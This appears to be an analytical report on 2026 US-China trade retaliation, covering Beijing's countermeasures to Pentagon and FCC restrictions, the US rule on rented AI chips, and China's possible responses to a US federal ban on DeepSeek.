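The listing changed little for the defence companies, because the December 2024 ban on dual-use exports to US military users was still in force. The listing extended that ban to any civilian work these companies do.

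Sources disagree more about the effect on the two rare earth companies. *China Hits Back*, by the Chinese price-reporting agency Shanghai Metals Market, argues that MP Materials will pay more for processing chemicals and that USA Rare Earth's magnet factory in Oklahoma could miss a 2028 opening date. But the ban covers only dual-use items, so China can still export ordinary chemicals to both companies. Kok reports that the factory was due to start production later in 2026 and that 2028 is the target for the company's mine in Texas. Geopolitechs thought the practical effect would be limited because neither company had much chance of getting Chinese heavy rare earths or separation technology anyway.

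### A purchasing ban on companies that could not sell

Also on 22 June, China's Finance Ministry told government bodies not to buy products made by 46 American companies. It gave no reason in the notice, but three days later MOFCOM (2026) said both the purchasing ban and the export ban were responses to the Pentagon's list.

This procurement ban matched the American measure more closely. Chinese agencies stopped buying from certain American companies because the Pentagon had stopped buying from certain Chinese ones. Geopolitechs says Beijing had used a similar ban against European makers of medical devices in 2025 but never before against American companies.

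The ban did almost no harm because of the companies it targeted. Most of the 46 were arms makers, including units of Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and General Dynamics, and the United States has banned arms sales to China since 1989. A few, such as the sensor maker Teledyne FLIR, do some civilian business in China, but little of it with the government. The Finance Ministry also exempted products from American-owned companies established in China, so an American manufacturer with a Chinese factory could keep its government customers. The exemption gave other foreign companies another reason to produce in China.

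Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that Beijing targeted different industries from the Pentagon. The Pentagon had added large consumer technology and biotechnology companies to its list, while China chose defence companies that already did hardly any trade with it, and rare earth producers. The law firm took this as a sign that Beijing wanted to avoid a serious escalation.

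Dylan Loh, a specialist in Chinese foreign policy whom Kok interviewed, thought Beijing would have found it difficult not to respond but did not want to appear to be escalating severely. The Finance Ministry's ban may still matter as a precedent, because officials could add American companies that do sell computers, software or medical equipment to Chinese agencies.

### What Beijing was answering in August

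The FCC was the more important of the August package's two American targets. Makers of electronic devices generally need the agency's approval to sell in the United States, and it has used this power to keep out new models of some foreign products. It restricted drones in December 2025, home routers in March 2026, and, in late July, humanoid robots and power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid.

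The FCC also moved against Chinese laboratories. In 2025 it barred testing by labs that the Chinese government owned or controlled, which excluded 23 labs (Shepardson, 2026, *FCC to vote on proposal to ban Chinese labs*). On 30 April 2026 it voted to advance a plan to exclude every lab in China, where the agency says about 75 percent of all electronics are tested.

The bans on drones, routers, robots and inverters do not mention China. The FCC bans a type of foreign product and then exempts many non-Chinese suppliers. American officials told Reuters reporters Martina and Alper that this low-profile method let Washington keep up pressure without upsetting relations with Beijing. Two people familiar with the matter also said Chinese officials had tried to talk to the FCC, which rebuffed them.

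The other target was Homeland Security, the department behind the DeepSeek order. On 31 July it added 43 Chinese companies to a list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. US customs presumes that goods from a listed company involve forced labour in Xinjiang, in western China, and blocks them unless the importer can prove otherwise. Beijing denies that such forced labour exists. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, the addition was the largest since the law passed in 2021 and brought the list to 187 companies, including producers of food, metals, medicines and textiles.

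The timing made matters worse because the two countries' chief trade negotiators had held a video call the day before. MOFCOM complained that Washington had gone ahead despite China's "repeated representations", meaning formal protests.

The ministry did not mention DeepSeek. Homeland Security had issued that order 12 days before the Chinese package but had not yet published it.

### The five countermeasures

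The ministry announced its response on 5 August and listed five measures.

Chinese officials now review every US-bound export of drones, key components and related technology on the dual-use control list, and exporters can't use simplified licensing. The measure responds to the FCC's drone restrictions, which are keeping Chinese drones out of the United States, and makes those drones harder for Americans to buy.

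China's restriction therefore helps the FCC on finished drones, but it threatens American drone makers that still need Chinese parts. McNabb (2026) also raises this problem in *China Tightens Drone Export Controls, Adding New Pressure to U.S. Supply Chains*. The White House acknowledged on 13 August that many of these companies rely heavily on foreign motors, speed controllers, batteries and docking stations. However, China's controls cover only certain technical specifications, so many ordinary parts may not need a licence. The harm depends on how many licence applications officials reject or delay.

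Chinese certification bodies had been hiring American ones for some factory inspections, and China's regulator suspended the practice. The inspections check that products with China Compulsory Certification still meet the standard. Many electrical and other products need this certification before anyone can sell them in China. The system covers 106 types of product, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures* (2026).

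This measure comes closest to copying the FCC's action against Chinese labs, since each government rejected the other country's inspectors. But most American electronics depend on testing in China, whereas the Chinese measure affects only follow-up visits by US-based certification bodies. Those bodies' customers can keep their certificates if they find another inspector. Wu and Leung (2026), in *'No choice but to take necessary countermeasures'*, say American manufacturers will have to use auditors based elsewhere or other approved bodies. This could raise their costs and cause some delays, but it does not close the Chinese market to them.

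The ministry put Compliance Testing LLC, a small testing laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, on the countermeasure list. It accused the company of helping the FCC harm China's sovereignty, security and development interests, but did not say what the company had done. Organisations and individuals in China may no longer do business with it.

The order covers only one company, Compliance Testing, although some English reports refer to sanctions on "US compliance testing companies". The company could lose Chinese manufacturers as clients when they seek approval to sell in America. Those manufacturers can use another lab, and the FCC does not depend on this one, so the sanction puts little pressure on the agency. It may mainly make other private companies more cautious about helping American regulators.

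The ministry opened a national security investigation into imported office printers and copiers that contain "foreign system software". The term covers drivers and built-in software that foreigners developed, tested or maintain, according to Xinhua's *China launches national security probe into imported office equipment featuring foreign software* (2026). The investigation was China's first of this kind. The ministry relied on the revised Foreign Trade Law, which had been in force for five months.

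Like the FCC's approach to routers and inverters, this measure covers a type of equipment and cites national security without naming a country. The concern is plausible because office copiers often store scanned documents. But the investigators will also examine how well China's own industry can meet demand, which has more to do with replacing imports than with finding security flaws.

The notice names no companies, but HP is the obvious American one at risk. Japanese companies such as Canon and Ricoh, which had nothing to do with the FCC's decisions, could suffer too. The investigation does not restrict any sales by itself. The ministry has until August 2027 to finish it and can extend that deadline, so it can see how relations with Washington develop before deciding on a penalty.

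**Organisations that trace forced labour.** China added six more American organisations to its countermeasure list for allegedly supporting sanctions over Xinjiang. Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir offer laboratory tests that can help show where cotton came from. Altana Technologies makes software for mapping supply chains. The Responsible Business Alliance is an industry group that sets labour standards for suppliers. The other two were Verite Group, based in Virginia, and the campaign group Human Rights in China.

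After Homeland Security blocked the goods of 43 Chinese companies, Beijing responded by cutting off organisations it accused of helping to identify such goods. A campaign group critical of the Chinese government had little business in China to lose, but the Responsible Business Alliance probably had more because many of its members buy from Chinese factories. The order may also affect those members directly. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) advises foreign investors to make sure their Chinese subsidiaries have no dealings with the listed organisations.

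### "Generally restrained"

The ministry called the package "generally restrained", as translated in Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). The ministry also said China valued the "hard-won stability" of trade relations and wanted to settle differences through talks. Xi was due in the United States the following month.

The details support that description. China reviewed drone exports and investigated printers without blocking either. Its two sanctions orders used only one of the penalties in the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, a ban on dealings with people and organisations in China, and did not freeze assets or bar anyone from the country. The ministry also left alone rare earth exports, large American technology companies and the suspensions under the truce.

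The word was also a warning, because it implied that Beijing could do much more. The ministry said it would take "further countermeasures" if the United States insisted on introducing new restrictions. Unlike its later statement on DeepSeek, this threat did not depend on a new restriction causing substantive harm.

On 13 August Trump announced tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones, and the FCC was already drafting a ban on new Chinese components for data centres. Taken literally, the ministry's threat would have required a response to the tariffs and to each later American restriction, but in October the ministry was still answering new American measures with warnings.

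On 6 August, one day after the package, the Cyberspace Administration opened a cybersecurity review of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, using the procedure that had led to the Micron ban. Experts quoted in the Shenzhen bulletin said the review was necessary for security and "not merely" a countermeasure, which comes close to admitting that it was partly one. The ministry had not included the review among its five measures, so a count of official countermeasures may understate the pressure Beijing applied.

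### From American act to Chinese response

The delays varied widely, even within the August package.

| American act | Date | Chinese countermeasures | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon list expanded | 8 June 2026 | 22 June | 14 days |
| FCC drone restrictions | December 2025 | 5 August | More than 7 months |
| FCC router restrictions | March 2026 | 5 August | More than 4 months |
| FCC vote on Chinese labs | 30 April 2026 | 5 August | 97 days |
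| FCC robot and inverter restrictions | Late July 2026 | 5 August | About a week |
| Forced-labour list expanded | 31 July 2026 | 5 August | 5 days |

In June, Beijing issued its warning five days after the American act and took countermeasures nine days after the warning. It responded more slowly in the FCC dispute. In May, the ministry promised "necessary measures" over the agency's treatment of Chinese telecoms carriers, according to a Global Times headline, but it did not retaliate for about three months. The FCC added more restrictions during that time.

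Chinese officials had probably prepared most of the five measures during the FCC dispute, before the forced-labour list came out. The list came out on a Friday and the measures the following Wednesday, and officials in at least two agencies could hardly have designed them in three working days. The list gave them a reason to act, or at least affected the date.

Beijing can move faster when it only has to add names to an existing list. On 24 July it put 14 European organisations on its export control list, one day after the European Union sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong (MOFCOM, 2026). Beijing therefore chose to retaliate slowly against the United States. Chinese officials had a truce to protect and a summit to prepare, and they had also tried to deal with the FCC privately.

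The gap between the May warning and the August package shows that silence after a threat is difficult to interpret. An observer in July could easily have concluded that the ministry would not act on its warning. But the package does not show that every vague warning eventually leads to action, because it took several further American measures to prompt it.

### What the two rounds achieved

Neither round appears to have changed American policy. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Martina and Alper, said a Chinese response did not mean the American measures would suddenly stop. The drone tariffs followed within days, and the Commerce Ministry was still complaining about the FCC in December.

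The first clear relief for a company on the Pentagon's list came from an American court. On 7 August a federal judge in Washington temporarily stopped the Pentagon from enforcing WuXi AppTec's listing while its lawsuit continued. According to the Shenzhen bulletin, the judge found that officials seemed to have misread a document about a state-linked fund, mistaking a figure on how the fund divided its investments for the size of its stake in WuXi AppTec. The ruling did not settle the case or help the other companies on the list. Alibaba had sued separately in June.

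China's retaliation did not seriously disrupt the truce either, since Xi's visit and the extension both went ahead in September. But the pauses China renewed in November covered only earlier listings, not the ten companies listed in June or the seven organisations sanctioned in August.

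## Beijing's options after the DeepSeek order, and what has happened since

China had not openly retaliated over the DeepSeek order by early December 2026, more than six weeks after it protested on 20 October. Neither Chinese officials nor news outlets had linked any measure to the order. Officials may have given private instructions, as they reportedly did over Nvidia's chips, but nobody has reported any.

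In November Beijing also extended its pauses on penalties against 11 US companies and on its ban on mineral exports. The extension for the companies carried out what negotiators had agreed in September, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026), so it is weak evidence of goodwill. It does show that the DeepSeek order was not serious enough to make Beijing break that agreement.

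### The American rule on rented chips

A larger dispute over AI began on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced chips. Earlier controls mainly covered where companies could ship the chips. A Chinese AI developer that could not import Nvidia's best processors could still legally rent them by the hour in Malaysia or Thailand, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that data centres abroad provide a quarter of China's computing power for AI research in 2026 and could provide a third in 2027, according to AiSeek's *US issues China-risk warning to companies with business interests there* (2026).

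Under the new rule, a Malaysian company that rents out Nvidia processors needs an American licence to use advanced chips in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Its supplier also needs a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, even if none of the customers are Chinese. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as the other countries newly subject to the shipping requirement, which exempts qualifying American-owned buyers. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a design from an unapproved company falls outside the controls.

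The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI dialogue with China, also heads the department that helped write the latest restriction on Chinese AI.

On 17 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary" steps, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said the same day that it hoped to settle the matter through consultation but would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", as translated in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

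Washington put the rule into force two days later, which seems to meet the ministry's condition. Five days after the rule took effect, the ministry extended the mineral pause, and no countermeasure had become public by early December. Unlike losing American agencies as users, losing rented chips could slow the training of Chinese models. If Beijing was willing to delay its response over the chips, it had little reason to act first over DeepSeek.

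### What the presidents left open in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a very friendly visit. Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

The two sides announced little of substance. They agreed to draw up a plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a framework they had unveiled in May. China's account of the meeting did not mention the trade truce, rare earths, chip controls or farm purchases, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne. Its reporters expected an extension of the truce to wait until the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Scott Kennedy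 of CSIS had said beforehand that the leaders might negotiate up to the January deadline, according to Ganglani's *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, reporting that the presidents agreed to maintain the truce and set basic safety limits for AI. The Reuters story reports only that Trump told the media they had discussed AI, so any agreement was probably informal.

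The AI dialogue, which the Commerce Ministry had recommended in its DeepSeek statement, had produced little by then. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that even the channel for reporting AI incidents was still only under discussion after the September summit. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments". There is no public sign that either government has raised DeepSeek in the dialogue. Talks about AI accidents are also poorly suited to settling what software the Department of Agriculture may buy, but they let Beijing press its complaint without retaliating.

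### The dispute over China's new laws

On 30 November the State Department, Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier. "All U.S. companies with business-related interests in China should be concerned," they wrote, as quoted by Lee (2026) in *Trump administration issues new warning to US companies about risks in China*.

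The three agencies objected to six decrees that China's State Council had adopted since April (China Money Network, *U.S. Agencies Warn of Heightened China Business Risks*, 2026). According to the agencies, one decree lets Chinese officials fine or prosecute companies for complying with American sanctions, export controls and other legal requirements. Another could penalise companies that try to depend less on Chinese suppliers. The agencies said Beijing had already used the new rules in May and August to discourage people from cooperating with European Union investigations of two Chinese companies.

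The Commerce Ministry replied on 1 December that the laws were defensive and targeted no country, and that companies obeying them had nothing to worry about. It cited a US-China Business Council survey in which 92 percent of American companies reported profits in China, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026). The figure is a good answer to the claim that China is a bad place to do business, but profits are a poor guide to how officials will use laws that are only months old.

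If the first decree is as broad as Washington says, Chinese officials could use it to punish companies that obey the DeepSeek order. They could, for example, punish an American software company with engineers in Shanghai for removing DeepSeek from a product it sells to federal agencies. They would first have to show that the company dropped DeepSeek because of the order, and the company could say that it had found a better model. No such case has become public.

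### Four possible replies

Beijing could answer the DeepSeek order in several ways, with very different costs.

| Reply | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban American AI from government systems | Very small, unless the ban also covers software written with AI | Very small, with the same exception |
| Punish an American company with large sales in China | Possibly billions of dollars | Risk to jobs, supplies, foreign investment and the truce |
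| Restrict Chinese open-weight models | Higher AI costs, growing over time | Fewer foreign users and less influence |
| Take no visible action | None | Washington may see further bans as safe |

#### A matching ban

The simplest reply would be to bar American AI from Chinese government systems. Beijing used this approach in June, when it answered the Pentagon's blacklist by barring 46 American companies from government purchasing. A Chinese expert quoted in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) praised that response for its clear boundaries. A ban on American AI models would be similarly limited and easy to defend as equal treatment.

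A Chinese ban on US chatbots would change almost nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and the authorities block Google's services. Companies also have to register a chatbot with Chinese regulators before offering it to the public.

A public Chinese ban on American AI would mostly formalise the caution that some Chinese organisations already show. Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). In September China's internet regulator was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). If so, Chinese officials had much the same worry about American AI as Homeland Security has about DeepSeek.

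American open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, are an exception, since Chinese agencies can already run them. But the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so an agency could easily replace Llama.

Beijing could do more damage by copying the vaguest wording in the American order, which covers products "developed using" DeepSeek. American programmers now write much of their code with AI, so a Chinese ban on anything developed using American models could cover most new American software, including updates to Windows. Microsoft would suffer more than OpenAI or Anthropic, though its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in 2024 that China provided only about 1.5 percent of its revenue.

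A broad ban on American software would force Chinese offices that still depend on it to replace it faster than planned, causing some disruption in those that have fallen behind. Many are already working on the switch. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that a confidential directive had told state-owned companies to replace foreign software by 2027.

#### Action against an American company

Beijing could hurt the United States much more by targeting a company with large sales in China. Apple had about $64 billion in sales in Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, in its 2025 fiscal year, or roughly $176 million a day. Losing one day of those sales would almost certainly cost Apple more than DeepSeek lost in federal business.

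Chinese officials could retaliate without opening a new case by announcing a finding in one of the unfinished investigations of Nvidia, Qualcomm or office printers and calling it routine.

A suitable target for retaliation is hard to find. The companies most likely to replace DeepSeek in American agencies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have almost nothing to lose in China. Apple and Qualcomm have a great deal to lose there but had no part in the order, and punishing either would also hurt Chinese manufacturers, as it would have during the Huawei dispute.

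A fine for Nvidia or Qualcomm would also go against what China promised in the truce and support the warning that Washington had just given American businesses. The Commerce Ministry had told foreign companies that they had nothing to fear if they followed the law, so it would look foolish for punishing one over a dispute about federal software. Such retaliation makes sense only if Washington does something much more damaging to Chinese AI.

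#### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

American companies have come to depend on Chinese models, which gives Beijing another way to respond. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, and said costs would probably rise for many businesses as a result (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026).

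Restrictions would work slowly, however, because China cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. An American start-up running a DeepSeek model on its own servers could keep using it indefinitely, and would notice the loss only as competitors moved to better models. It might then have to pay more for an American model. Beijing could cut off access to Chinese companies' online services faster, but most customers could switch to another supplier within days or weeks.

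After a cut-off, Chinese AI companies would immediately lose foreign users, and developers abroad would be reluctant to rely on them again. It would also help American officials, who are looking for ways to discourage the use of Chinese models.

The Chinese government has not settled its policy on open models. In a speech in July, Xi called for encouraging open source while keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both and has not decided how to balance them. Beijing could eventually restrict open models because it fears cyberattacks or losing valuable technology. The DeepSeek order gives it no additional reason to do so, and two days after protesting against the order, officials let DeepSeek complete its registration for releasing models abroad.

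#### No visible reply

Beijing's remaining option is to leave the threat unfulfilled, and as of early December it had not acted. Doing nothing does not harm the United States and protects the truce, but it risks leading Washington to conclude that it can issue similar orders against Alibaba or Moonshot without consequences.

Beijing can reduce that danger by being slow to keep its own promises. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official now at a Beijing think tank, told Reuters that China had learned not to fulfil its side of a promise all at once. In November China was still far behind on promised farm purchases other than soybeans, and rare earth shipments remained far below their level before the trade war worsened in 2025. Both shortfalls began before the DeepSeek order became public, so they are not a response to it. But officials could prolong them to press Washington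 over American technology restrictions generally, without announcing a countermeasure or naming the restriction that provoked it.

### A routine protest or a claim for later

Few analysts have discussed the DeepSeek threat itself. Comments on related disputes support two ways of understanding it.

Shen's comments fit the view that the threat was a routine protest. Speaking about American technology restrictions in general, he told Reuters, "The Chinese see these noises as a natural part of the relationship." He expected the next Trump-Xi meeting to be about stability. On this reading, the Commerce Ministry had to defend a famous Chinese company but never intended to endanger the truce over it.

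The small size of the loss supports this. The order applies to 102 civilian agencies, but no public disclosures show that any of them used DeepSeek in its working systems beforehand, according to *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The ministry also left the order out of its list of American offences on 1 December. Six weeks of inaction is weaker support, because Beijing had a summit to host in November and was due to meet Trump again in December, so it had good reason to delay even a serious countermeasure.

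The other possibility is that Beijing was preparing a claim to use if Washington restricted Chinese AI more widely. China Economic Review's *Tit for tat* (2026) read the June retaliation this way, calling it largely symbolic and perhaps a warning against further restrictions on Chinese companies with strong American business. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), columnist Catherine Thorbecke similarly argued that the draft AI export controls made clear Beijing could cut off its models, though it was not doing so. Neither was writing about the DeepSeek threat, but the same reasoning could apply to it.

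This view better explains the wording of the threat. Beijing promised to respond to acts that "substantively" harm China, but the order costs DeepSeek almost nothing. The promise makes more sense as a warning about private customers, who matter far more to Chinese AI companies than federal agencies do.

American officials have considered acting against those customers. In July, CNBC reported that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI, according to Engadget (Cooper, 2026). By November, the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder plan to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models. It was unclear whether the plan had much support, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Congress could also demand tougher action, since members of both parties were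 pressing for a harder line on China.

The disclosure plan is also evidence that Washington wants to avoid a fight. Officials were considering it partly because it would discourage the use of Chinese AI without a new restriction that might anger Beijing. If they keep to that approach, China may never have to decide whether to act on its threat.

The evidence so far favours the view that Beijing's protest over the order is routine. It does not rule out the other view, because a ministry can make a routine protest and still cite it later. Under both views, China will do nothing about the order alone. They differ only on what would follow a wider restriction.

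A disclosure rule would be a difficult case for Beijing. Washington could say it had banned nothing, but if Airbnb dropped Qwen to avoid bad publicity, Alibaba would lose a prominent user and possibly a paying customer. The Commerce Ministry could then cite a specific commercial loss, which it cannot do over DeepSeek.
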